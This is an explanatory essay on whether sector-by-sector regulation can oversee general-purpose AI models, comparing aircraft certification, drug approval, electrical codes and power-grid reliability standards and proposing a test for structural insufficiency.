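# Sector Regulators and General-Purpose Technologies: Is AI Too General for Sectoral Oversight?

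## Sectors, general-purpose technologies and the question between them

Governments mostly regulate by sector. One authority approves medicines, another supervises banks, and another certifies aircraft. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits this arrangement awkwardly because the same product can be used in many sectors at once. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a clinic, a bank and a school all subscribe to the same AI model, built by one company. The clinic uses it to draft consultation notes, the bank to screen loan applications, and the school to tutor pupils in algebra. A health regulator oversees the clinic, a financial supervisor the bank, and an education authority the school.

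Each of these authorities has a remit, meaning the activities, products and harms over which it has legal power. If the model leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's notes, the mistake happens in a clinic and hurts the clinic's patient, so the health regulator can order the clinic to have a doctor check every draft. This is a sector-bounded hazard, one that arises in a single identifiable activity or product class, so that one regulator can see and control most of it. A crack in an aircraft wing and a toxic side effect of a drug are other examples. Sectoral oversight means leaving the regulation of AI to the existing authority for each field of use. Much of the argument over it is about how many of AI's dangers are sector-bounded.

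### What makes a technology general-purpose

The main reason to expect other kinds of danger is that AI seems to be what economists call a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the computer. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the criteria in 1995. A general-purpose technology is pervasive, meaning that it spreads to most sectors. It keeps improving, which keeps lowering its cost to users. It also prompts complementary innovation, meaning that the sectors that adopt it invent new products and ways of working based on it, as manufacturers eventually did with the electric motor.

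*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a paper on employment, states in a single sentence that AI meets all three criteria. That is a little hasty, because the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strong on improvement but mixed on pervasiveness and thinnest on complementary innovation.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) assessed generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, against the criteria. On improvement, they set aside gains from spending more on bigger models and found plenty of progress at constant cost. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Graphics processors, the type of chip on which developers train such models, also improved, from 0.3 trillion calculations a second for a $349 processor in 2007 to 15.1 trillion for a $299 one in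 2024.

How pervasive AI appears depends on what one counts. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI at work, and about 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form. Allen attributes much of the spread to firm size. Companies with 250 or more employees are only 0.9 per cent of American firms but account for 56.2 per cent of employment, and they adopt the most. Firm size cannot explain the whole gap, however. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted firms by employment in the Census Bureau survey that produced the 18 per cent figure, and the share rose only to 32 per cent. The remaining 46-point difference from the 78 per cent figure must have other causes, perhaps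 the wording of the questions or who answered them, both of which Allen mentions.

Wording certainly matters. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traced what happened when the Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Around 12 per cent of the largest firms had said yes in September 2025; by February 2026, under the broader question, around 30 per cent did. Comparisons across that break are close to worthless. Under the broader question alone, though, use has clearly risen. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running table of the Census results, shows the share of all firms going from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. (The Bureau then changed the question again, this time to ask about "Super Intelligence",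 and got 25.0 per cent for the two weeks to 1 November.)

AI use differs a good deal between sectors. In early May 2026, 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance and around 14 per cent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Agriculture, transport and construction also trail, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the national survey. Use also tends to be limited. Of the firms that use AI, 57 per cent use it in no more than three business functions, according to the trade publication TechInformed's report on the Census study. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 per cent use it to help with tasks, while only 2 per cent report cutting jobs.

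That leaves complementary innovation, about which Bresnahan himself recently had doubts. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), Bresnahan (2024) observed that early commercial uses of AI were extremely profitable but narrow, succeeding where firms did not first have to undergo a digital transformation. He argued that AI would need some new innovations to spread across many sectors.

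AI has already led to some follow-on innovations. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT itself as one, since it put a conversational interface on models that had been awkward to use, and they add coding assistants, toolkits that connect AI to robots, and software agents that handle health-care paperwork. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) also finds AI spreading increasingly through integration into applied fields, although its patent data stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that ordinary firms will reorganise themselves around the technology, which Baily and colleagues call an open question. Their precedent suggests that productivity gains could be slow, since the foundations of modern computing were in place by the end of the 1940s and the surge in productivity came some fifty years later.

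AI therefore meets the criterion of improvement. It has spread widely, though hardly yet deeply, and has begun to prompt complementary innovation. An economist forecasting growth would want more than this, but a regulator can run into difficulty with much less. A model used in medicine, banking and teaching falls under three authorities at once, even if it has transformed none of those fields.

### One model in many remits

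Wide use of a technology need not in itself be a problem for sector regulators. Electric motors are everywhere, but the motor in a lift and the motor in a dentist's drill are different products, and different authorities can inspect them. The clinic, the bank and the school are unusual because they share a single product. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many different products. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar definition, based on "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks.

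Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why such models fit poorly with rules that legislators wrote for an older kind of AI. A bank might, for example, train a model on its past loans to predict who will default. An examiner can hold back some of those loans, run the model on them, and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. The test has an obvious target and a known range of inputs, and a second examiner can repeat it. By contrast, the developer of the model that the bank shares with the clinic and the school trained it largely by having it fill in missing words in enormous quantities of text, without lending in mind. A high score on a general reasoning test is weak evidence of how that model will treat a particular bank's applicants, and the bank's own instructions and adjustments will change its behaviour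 further.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The developer of a purpose-built credit model knows what its customer will do with it, but the developer of a general-purpose model may be unable to foresee most of its uses. A bank that adapts such a model may be unable to tell whether a bad decision came from the model or from the bank's own changes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that governments should generally regulate the uses of AI and keep rules about models as a last resort, since a rule that must fit loans, children's stories and computer code alike can only be shallow. This supports sectoral oversight. But they also grant that a few developers now supply everyone else and have an outsized influence over what gets built. It is not obvious that a regulator that oversees the firms in one sector also oversees a supplier shared by all of them.

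### Gradual risk

Gradual risk is the risk of severe, hard-to-reverse harm from many small changes that accumulate. It needs no single catastrophic event to start it.

Unlike gradual harm, a sudden catastrophe happens on a particular day. After an attack with a weapon that an AI system helped to design, for example, there is an event to investigate and usually someone to hold responsible. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, similarly distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" paths to the collapse of civilisation. Gradual risk is broader than the accumulative path (discussed later), because it includes harms that are severe and very hard to undo but fall well short of collapse.

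### Three complaints and one test

Critics of sectoral oversight often run three complaints together. They need separating, because they call for quite different remedies.

One complaint is that regulators lack capacity. The education authority may have the legal power to ask whether the algebra tutor serves pupils with weak English as well as it serves others, but employ nobody who could find out. Giving the authority the money and permission to hire such people would solve this.

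Another is that the law leaves gaps between regulators' remits. If a parent buys the same tutoring service for use at home, an education authority with power only over schools cannot act, however skilled its staff are. The company that built the model is not a clinic, a bank or a school, so the three authorities may all lack the power to make it hand over its test results. A legislature can close such gaps by extending an authority's remit.

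The remaining complaint is structural insufficiency, a shortfall that would persist even if every sector regulator were competent, funded and fully empowered within its remit. Suppose that over ten years, doctors get out of the habit of composing notes, loan officers stop weighing applications for themselves, and pupils stop writing out their own reasoning. The notes are accurate, the loans are sound and the exam results hold up, so each regulator has good reason to be satisfied. Meanwhile the country has lost, in every field at once, many of the people who could do the work or check it if the model went wrong or its maker withdrew it. The part of this loss that falls within any one regulator's remit is too small to justify stepping in.

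The example is hypothetical, and a separate section examines the data on whether anything like it is happening. It shows that a critic who rejects sectoral oversight as such has to show that it is structurally insufficient. Hiring engineers can fix a regulator's lack of them, and amending a statute can close a gap between two regulators' remits. Neither problem is a reason to think that sectors are the wrong units for oversight.

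The sections that follow therefore test whether an alleged harm from AI would still get past sector regulators if each had all the staff, skill and legal power it could use inside its own field. If it would not, the complaint was about capacity or gaps, however large the harm may be.

A shortfall is only a gap if the legislature can close it by widening a regulator's remit and still have a sector regulator. If the health regulator needs power over one more product, the legislature can close the gap by granting it. A regulator with power over the combined effects of medicine, banking and schooling would no longer be a sector regulator, so the critic would be right that the shortfall is structural. This answers the objection that a legislature could dodge the test by drawing a wide enough remit.

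However, structural insufficiency would prove less than some critics suppose. It would show that sector regulators are not enough on their own, but the case for a new AI agency would need a further argument, because governments already have bodies that look across the whole economy, such as central banks and competition authorities, and these may catch harms that every sector regulator misses. The test is also hard to apply because nobody has ever observed a perfect sector regulator, so the evidence has to be indirect. Much of it comes from the record of older technologies and from cases in which governments did build oversight across sectors.

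### Four positions

There are four positions on how to oversee AI, and a government could adopt more than one of them. Defenders of sectoral oversight argue that sector regulators are enough if they have proper staff and powers, because the harm AI does depends on how people use it. Supporters of developer-level regulation would place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of who later uses them. Those who favour a horizontal law want a single AI statute that applies in every field. Advocates of systemic oversight would add powers to monitor and act on effects that arise from many sectors together rather than from one product or firm.

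## How aviation and medicines are regulated, and what those regimes depend on

Aviation and medicines are the usual examples of sectoral oversight that works. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines. Each agency can keep a product off the market until its maker has shown that it meets the agency's standards. Each got much of its power after disasters that existing law had done little to prevent.

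### Certifying an airliner

On 30 June 1956, TWA and United airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were in uncontrolled airspace, where crews had to spot and avoid other aircraft by eye. The collision helped persuade Congress to pass the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which put air traffic control and safety rules under the agency now called the FAA. According to the National Academies, the Act replaced a 1938 law that had replaced one from 1926, and in recodified form it is still the source of the FAA's powers.

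An airliner needs three kinds of certificate before it can carry passengers (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the manufacturer's ability to reproduce it reliably, and an airworthiness certificate approves each aircraft that leaves the factory.

The type certificate takes the most work. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the maker begins by briefing the agency on the aircraft and its intended use. The agency then sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet. If the design has a new feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The maker next drafts a plan for each regulation, naming the test, analysis or simulation that will show compliance. The FAA checks that the method is sound, so the maker knows in advance what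 will count as passing. Ground tests, prototype inspections and test flights follow. The FAA estimates that certifying a new type takes five to nine years.

The FAA audits a maker's organisation, factory and quality system before issuing a production certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a maker with the certificate can get airworthiness certificates for its aircraft without further proof, while one without it must present every aircraft to the FAA for inspection. The FAA also licenses people, including pilots, mechanics and the dispatchers who plan flights. American airline pilots generally need at least 1,500 hours of flying time.

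Oversight continues once the aircraft is in service. Airlines and repair stations must report serious failures and defects to the FAA, which keeps the reports in a central database and looks for trends. If an aircraft crashes, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so it has no rules of its own to defend when it looks for the cause. The FAA then decides on a remedy and can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders every operator of that aircraft type to inspect, repair or replace the faulty part.

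After two fatal Boeing 737 crashes in the United States in the 1990s, for example, the NTSB concluded that the unit controlling the rudder could jam. The FAA ordered extra inspections and in 2002, years after the crashes, required operators to replace the rudder control system on every affected 737 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing*, 2024).

The worldwide risk of death in air travel fell roughly fortyfold, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to research reported by MIT News. The same research shows that it fell in every decade between, from one per 750,000 in 1978–87 to one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007. American airlines flew more than 175 million hours between 2013 and 2022 and had 15 deaths in fatal crashes, the Congressional Research Service reports. That is slightly below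 one death per 10 million flight hours, the level of risk that the FAA treats as acceptable for a large aircraft.

Flying has become safer partly because of regulation and partly because engines, navigation and flight simulators improved enormously. Certification and accident investigation helped turn those improvements, and the lessons from each crash, into requirements for every airline.

### Approving a medicine

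In 1937, an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test the product for safety. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

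That law's weakness was that an application took effect automatically after a set period unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the application from taking effect by repeatedly asking for better safety data. Doctors abroad then found that the drug caused severe malformations, especially of the limbs, when women took it early in pregnancy. It harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had explicitly approved it, and made them prove that the drug worked as well as that it was safe.

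A company today starts by testing a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. Trials can begin if the agency does not object within 30 days and an ethics board has agreed. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find out what dose people can tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients with the disease to get a first indication of whether it works. In phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, whom they assign to groups at random so that a difference in results is likely to come from the drug.

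The company and the FDA generally agree beforehand on a phase 3 trial's endpoint, the result it will measure, such as survival after five years or a fall in blood pressure. The FDA's reviewers then examine the results, and inspectors may visit the factory. If the benefits outweigh the risks, the agency approves the drug for a stated use, such as treating high blood pressure in adults. The approved label lists that use, the dose and the known dangers, and the company may not promote the drug for anything else.

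Even a large trial will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000. Companies must therefore report serious adverse events after a drug goes on sale, and doctors and patients can report them too. The FDA can add warnings to the label, demand further studies or withdraw its approval. It can also bar individuals or companies from the industry for misconduct and have border officials detain suspect imports, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a possible model for AI oversight. The institute considers control over market entry the agency's most important power, because a company that fails to satisfy the FDA cannot sell its drug.

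### What the regimes depend on

Aviation and medicines regulation both depend on six conditions: a discrete product, approval before sale, a stated use, an agreed outcome to test for, harms that officials can count and trace, and one authority with the power to stop sales. General-purpose AI models partly meet some of these conditions and barely meet others.

An aircraft type is a discrete product. Its design stays the same until the maker applies to change it, and anyone can check whether a particular aircraft matches. A version of an AI model is also discrete, in that it is a fixed set of numbers that an examiner could test and store. But people use the model through a service that combines it with the developer's instructions, the customer's own data and perhaps a search engine, and any of these can change overnight. A regulator could therefore approve a version of a model without having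 approved the way a bank later uses it.

The United States has no general requirement that AI developers get approval before entering the market. The AI Now Institute points to a certification process for cloud services that hold federal data, but that process does not apply to the whole industry. Requiring approval would also mean defining what counts as entering the market. The institute observes that if the definition included any company that develops AI for its own use, Walmart would be an AI company. If it included only sales, a developer could use a powerful model in-house for months without approval. A legislature could settle these questions when drafting the law, as proposals for an "FDA for AI" assume.

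The stated use is harder to supply for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. When a drug company says that its pill is for high blood pressure, nearly everything that follows, from the choice of patients to the wording of the label, depends on that statement. The model's maker could list its uses, but the list would be either too long to test or too vague to mean much. (The same reliance on intended use limits the FDA's power over chatbots, as a later section explains.) A company that builds a narrower product on the model, such as software that drafts consultation notes, can state a use. This counts in favour of sectoral oversight, because it suggests that health regulators can examine the note-drafting software much as they examine other medical products.

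Without a stated use, there can hardly be an agreed endpoint. AI developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, but these scores are poor substitutes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that a score becomes less useful as a measure once developers start to optimise for it, and that researchers have documented test questions leaking into training data. A drug company has no equivalent way to prepare a molecule for a trial. Keeping the test questions secret may help. In the paper's simulation of developers, customers and regulators, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. A simulation cannot establish what real companies would do, but this one suggests that secrecy alone may not produce a trustworthy endpoint.

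Aviation's standard for software does not work for machine learning either. For the most safety-critical programs, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement and every requirement must have a test. Code that serves no requirement counts as a fault, even if it runs correctly. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) draws on European aviation papers to explain that a neural network's behaviour comes from its training, so there are no lines of code to match to requirements. Zietsman is promoting his own framework for AI documents, but this explanation does not depend on it.

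Crashes are easy to count, and flight recorders help investigators trace their causes. The malformations caused by thalidomide were traceable because they were otherwise so rare that a cluster stood out. A drug that makes a common illness slightly more common is much harder to detect. Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, which millions of people have anyway. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed the increased risk. Some harms from AI, like the penicillin allergy missing from the clinic's notes, resemble a crash. Many of the slower ones would look more like those from Vioxx, but a comparison group may be difficult to find if nearly everybody uses the same few models.

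Slow harm within one sector is sometimes visible, though. Elias cites research showing that pilots' manual flying skills decline when they fly highly automated aircraft. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that airlines trained pilots adequately to monitor the automation. Congress then told the agency to check that training covered both monitoring and manual flying. Officials acted on this gradual loss of skill because pilots already had to train and demonstrate their skills under one regulator's rules. The loan officers and doctors in the earlier hypothetical do not share a regulator, and few of them regularly have to show that they can still do the work unaided.

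The FAA can ground a type of aircraft, and the FDA can take a drug off the market. No American agency has comparable power over general-purpose models as such, although European Union law gives the European Commission something closer to it. A health regulator could order clinics to stop using a model with a dangerous fault, but banks and schools would keep using it until their own authorities acted.

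A legislature could create the missing approval gate and the missing authority, but it could not give a general-purpose model a single use or a single endpoint. An agency with the FDA's powers would therefore not automatically get the FDA's results, because it would still have to decide what a model must be safe for.

### The 737 MAX and the maker's expertise

These conditions do not always hold, even in aviation. In 2021 the FAA had about 1,350 certification staff overseeing some 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that dealt mainly with Boeing's airliners had about 40, according to Elias. The agency has therefore long delegated much of its checking to the manufacturers' own employees, who act on its behalf while the manufacturers pay them.

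The Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s design, had larger engines mounted further forward, which affected how the nose pitched up and down. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down in rare conditions. On the aircraft that later crashed, MCAS relied on a single sensor, although each aircraft had two. Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, after test flights had begun. That September, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing. Certification was complete by March 2017.

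On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led Boeing's MCAS software to force the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Within two weeks, the FAA ordered new procedures for pilots. By late November, its analysts estimated that unless Boeing changed the software, the aircraft would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the acceptable rate, and around 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. But the agency judged that the new procedures would contain the risk until July 2019. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

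The FAA maintains that it has never let companies certify themselves and that its own experts took part in flight tests of MCAS. But according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. Elias reports that the FAA did not see the full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees doing the delegated work, almost 40 per cent of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Perhaps the most troubling finding is that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process.

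By the test for structural insufficiency, this was mainly a failure of capacity. The FAA had the legal power to demand everything it needed to know about MCAS, and Congress could respond without changing the sectoral model. A 2020 law made it illegal to interfere with employees doing delegated work and tightened the FAA's supervision of them. *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that the 737 MAX 10, which the FAA approved on 20 October 2026, is the first airliner certified under that law's full requirements. Airlines have until October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash, to fit further protections against false sensor readings on existing MAX aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

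The FAA still relies on Boeing for some certification work. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, reported that it restored the power in full in July 2026. For the preceding months, Boeing and the FAA had issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and the agency said that the quality findings were comparable whoever did the inspecting. This is decent evidence about Boeing's inspections of finished aircraft, but it is little evidence of whether the FAA would now understand a novel design in time.

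An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. Boeing's engineers could explain MCAS once the FAA asked the right questions, because people had written its rules. An AI developer may be unable to explain why a model rejected a particular loan application, even after giving the regulator all of the model's parameters.

Medicines regulation also depends on money from the companies it regulates. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that applicants' fees fund 65 per cent of the FDA's work, and argues that this gives the industry leverage. The fees also pay for reviewers whom Congress might not otherwise fund, so ending the fees could make the agency more independent but less capable.

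### Off-label prescribing

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, but it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Once a drug is on sale, a doctor may generally prescribe it for other conditions too. This off-label prescribing is common and often good care. For example, companies rarely test cancer drugs on every type of tumour, and many medicines used in children's hospitals have trial data only from adults.

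It also means that patients take drugs for uses that lack the evidence the FDA would demand. The agency first approved gabapentin for epilepsy, but doctors came to prescribe it widely for many kinds of pain and for psychiatric conditions. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, had illegally promoted some of these uses, and in 2004 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $430 million. The penalty was for the company's marketing, and doctors remained free to prescribe the drug as before.

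Off-label prescribing is tolerable largely because the decision is made by a licensed doctor who knows the patient's history and can lose that licence for recklessness. Most users of a general-purpose AI model have no such intermediary, whether they are a teenager asking about medication or an accountant asking about tax law. The model was also never approved for a particular use, so neither of these uses can be classed as off-label.

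### Opioids

The opioid epidemic is the more worrying precedent for gradual risk because it began with a product that regulators had approved. In 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, for moderate to severe pain. Its original label included a statement that slow absorption was believed to reduce the drug's potential for abuse, although no trial had shown this. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, marketed it aggressively to general practitioners. Doctors then wrote many of the prescriptions for chronic conditions such as back pain, which the approval's broad wording allowed.

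The trials had measured pain relief over weeks, but many patients took opioids for months or years. The trials did not measure addiction across whole communities, and a reviewer looking at individual patients would not readily see the effect of leftover pills in millions of homes. The FDA strengthened the warnings and removed the claim about abuse in 2001, and a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. By then deaths had been rising for years. As prescription opioids became harder to get or abuse, many users moved to heroin, and illicit fentanyl later made the supply far deadlier. More than 700,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2022. It is uncertain how many of those deaths would have happened without OxyContin, particularly in the later years, when fentanyl dominated.

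Sectoral oversight might have prevented this. The FDA had power over the label and could have demanded better evidence before accepting the claim about abuse, so the early failure was largely a misjudgement within its own remit. The later stages are harder to assign to one agency. State medical boards supervised the doctors, the Drug Enforcement Administration limited how much oxycodone companies could make, and police dealt with the heroin. Although each had some power over the problem, it grew for two decades.

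Officials could at least track overdose deaths, because death certificates usually name the drug. A gradual loss of skill or judgement across many professions would leave no such record.

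## How electricity and the internet were regulated

Electricity and the internet spread through most of the economy without any agency approving them the way the FDA approves a drug. As they spread, insurers, engineers and governments wrote separate rules for separate parts of them, such as house wiring, the price of power and the honesty of online advertisements. Some of these sets of rules worked very well, but harms that cut across them went unaddressed for much longer.

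### Fuses, plugs and fire insurers

Thomas Edison's company opened New York's first public power station, on Pearl Street, in 1882. Fire insurers paid for the damage electricity caused, so they took its dangers seriously early on. According to Earley's *125 and Counting* (2021), one group of insurers reported electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, the jute front of an electrical display kept catching fire, and the organisers brought in William Merrill, a young inspector from Boston. In March 1894, he ran the first test at the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he had two employees, $350 of equipment and the backing of two regional organisations of fire insurers.

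Testing products did not settle how to install them, and by 1896 the United States had five incompatible electrical codes, so a manufacturer could hardly design one product for the whole country. That year, 23 people representing insurers, manufacturers, telegraph companies, architects and fire engineers met in New York to write a single code. They sent a draft to 1,200 reviewers in America and Europe and published the first National Electrical Code in 1897. Earley quotes a warning against excessive caution from the minutes of the first meeting, which cite London as a place where the Board of Trade's strict rules had supposedly stifled the whole business.

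Insurers could enforce this electrical code, which no legislature had written, because they could charge more for a badly wired building or refuse to cover it. They also employed most of the inspectors. Cities and states later adopted the code as law and hired their own inspectors.

The rules worked largely because they kept each danger in one place. A fuse contains a strip of metal that melts when the current rises above what the wires can safely carry. If a toaster's frayed cord causes a short circuit, the fuse cuts off that circuit without affecting the house next door, a protection with no obvious counterpart in general-purpose AI models. A standard plug and voltage also let people check each part separately. A laboratory can test a toaster, and an inspector can approve a kitchen, without knowing which toaster will be used in which kitchen.

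Federal agencies arrived much later and built on this private system. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which Congress created in 1970, made employers responsible for electrical safety at work. It accepts product tests from private laboratories it recognises, including Underwriters Laboratories. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, created in 1972, can order companies to recall dangerous appliances. At about the same time, the code began to require ground-fault interrupters on some outlets, which shut off the power in a fraction of a second if current is leaking, perhaps through a person.

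There is no consistent count of electrical deaths from the 1880s to the present. Among American workers, deaths from contact with electric current fell from 334 in 1992 to 126 in 2020, even as the workforce grew. These figures begin almost a century after the first electrical code, and they can't establish which layer of oversight reduced deaths. People now use far more electricity than the mill owners did, yet few people expect electric lighting to start a mill fire.

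### State commissions and the holding companies

Prices were a separate problem from safe wiring. Running two sets of power lines down every street is wasteful, so electricity supply tends towards local monopoly. In 1907, New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electricity companies, and most other states followed over the next decade or so. A commission typically let one company serve an area, and in return set its prices and required it to serve everyone there. The industry had partly invited this. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, had called for state regulation in 1898, when the likely alternative was a takeover by cities.

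State commissions could not control the price of electricity sold across state lines. In 1927, the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price that one of its companies charged a customer in Massachusetts. No federal agency could set it either. Congress closed this gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which divided authority over wholesale and retail sales between the federal government and the states (National Governors Association, 2021). The Federal Power Commission regulated wholesale sales between states, and the states kept control of the prices that households pay.

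Ownership was harder for the states to regulate. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity industry. A holding company could own utilities in a dozen states and charge each of them inflated fees. Each state commission saw only its local subsidiary and, however well it did its job, could not break up the whole group. Congress responded in 1935 by giving that power to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator.

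The United States had a code for wiring, laboratories to test products, state commissions for retail prices, and federal agencies for wholesale trade and corporate structure, but nobody was responsible for keeping the grid as a whole from collapsing. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) recommends a similar layer-by-layer approach to AI, with railroads as the precedent.

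### The blackout of 1965

In 1965, utilities had no economical way to store large amounts of electricity, so power stations had to generate it at the moment people used it. Operators also could not steer it down a chosen line, because current divides among all the available paths. If one line fails, its load moves immediately to the others. If those lines were already near their limits, they may disconnect too and shift an even larger load to the remaining lines, a process called a cascade.

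At 5:16 p.m. on 9 November 1965, a relay designed to disconnect a power line when its load passed a set level cut off one of five lines carrying power north from a hydroelectric station on the Ontario side of the Niagara River. The load shifted to the other four lines, and their relays disconnected them within about two and a half seconds. Power that had been flowing towards Toronto then surged south into the United States. The Federal Power Commission (1965) estimated that the blackout directly affected 30 million people across 80,000 square miles, in some places for more than half a day.

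Appliance testing could not have prevented the 1965 Northeast blackout, which would have happened even if every lamp and lift motor in New York had been in perfect order. The relay that triggered it operated at the level its engineers had set. New York's state commission had no authority over equipment in Ontario, and an Ontario official who inspected only the Niagara station could not have judged what its failure might do to 28 American utilities without knowing how they were running their systems.

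The United States already had a specialised federal agency, the Federal Power Commission, but it did not help either. The Commission told the President that it had no specific responsibility for the reliability of service. It licensed hydroelectric projects but could not license other power stations or transmission lines, and it could only encourage utilities to connect their systems.

### From voluntary to mandatory standards

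Utilities responded in 1968 by founding the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write common standards. Its central rule, known as N-1, requires operators to run the system so that it could always survive losing its most important line or power station. If they lose one, they have up to 30 minutes to restore the system's ability to survive another loss. Compliance was voluntary and relied on peer pressure and mutual interest. After a blackout in New York City in 1977, Congress let the federal government propose standards, but these would also have been voluntary, and according to NERC the government never proposed any.

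On 14 August 2003, heavily loaded power lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed. Alarms meant to warn operators malfunctioned, and about 300 transmission lines eventually went down, according to Colorado Country Life's *Challenges Remain 50 Years After the Great Northeast Blackout*. An estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

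Ohio's regulators could perhaps have prevented the first failures by making the utility trim its trees, but they could not have made the wider grid robust against the next fault. North America had about 140 control areas, each balancing its own supply and demand while sharing lines with its neighbours. The organisation that coordinated reliability for the Ohio utility oversaw 37 of these areas, from Manitoba to Kentucky, and had less authority over its members than its counterpart to the east. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force made 46 recommendations and considered the most important to be that Congress make the reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

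Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, 40 years after a relay tripped in Ontario and set off the Northeast blackout. The act gave authority over the standards to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the Federal Power Commission's successor. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write and enforce them, and approved 83 in 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

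The delay in moving from voluntary to mandatory grid standards may have been tolerable. Soon after the 2003 blackout, the trade magazine ENR judged in *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* that the voluntary system had worked reasonably well for 37 years. That is somewhat generous, given that New York City went dark in 1977 and a cascade cut off several million customers in the western states in 1996. But mandatory powers have not prevented major failures either. After power stations in Texas froze in 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended better protection against cold. By February 2021, the regulators had the legal power to require that protection but had not yet used it. That month, a colder storm knocked out so much generation that Texas operators had to cut off millions of customers to save the grid from a complete collapse. The state attributed 246 deaths to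 the storm.

The grid's vulnerability was a gap under the test for structural insufficiency, because Congress needed only to widen the remit of FERC, which is still an energy regulator. The blackouts show that a regulator can oversee every component and still miss a danger that comes from the connections between them, but they don't show that sectors are the wrong units for oversight.

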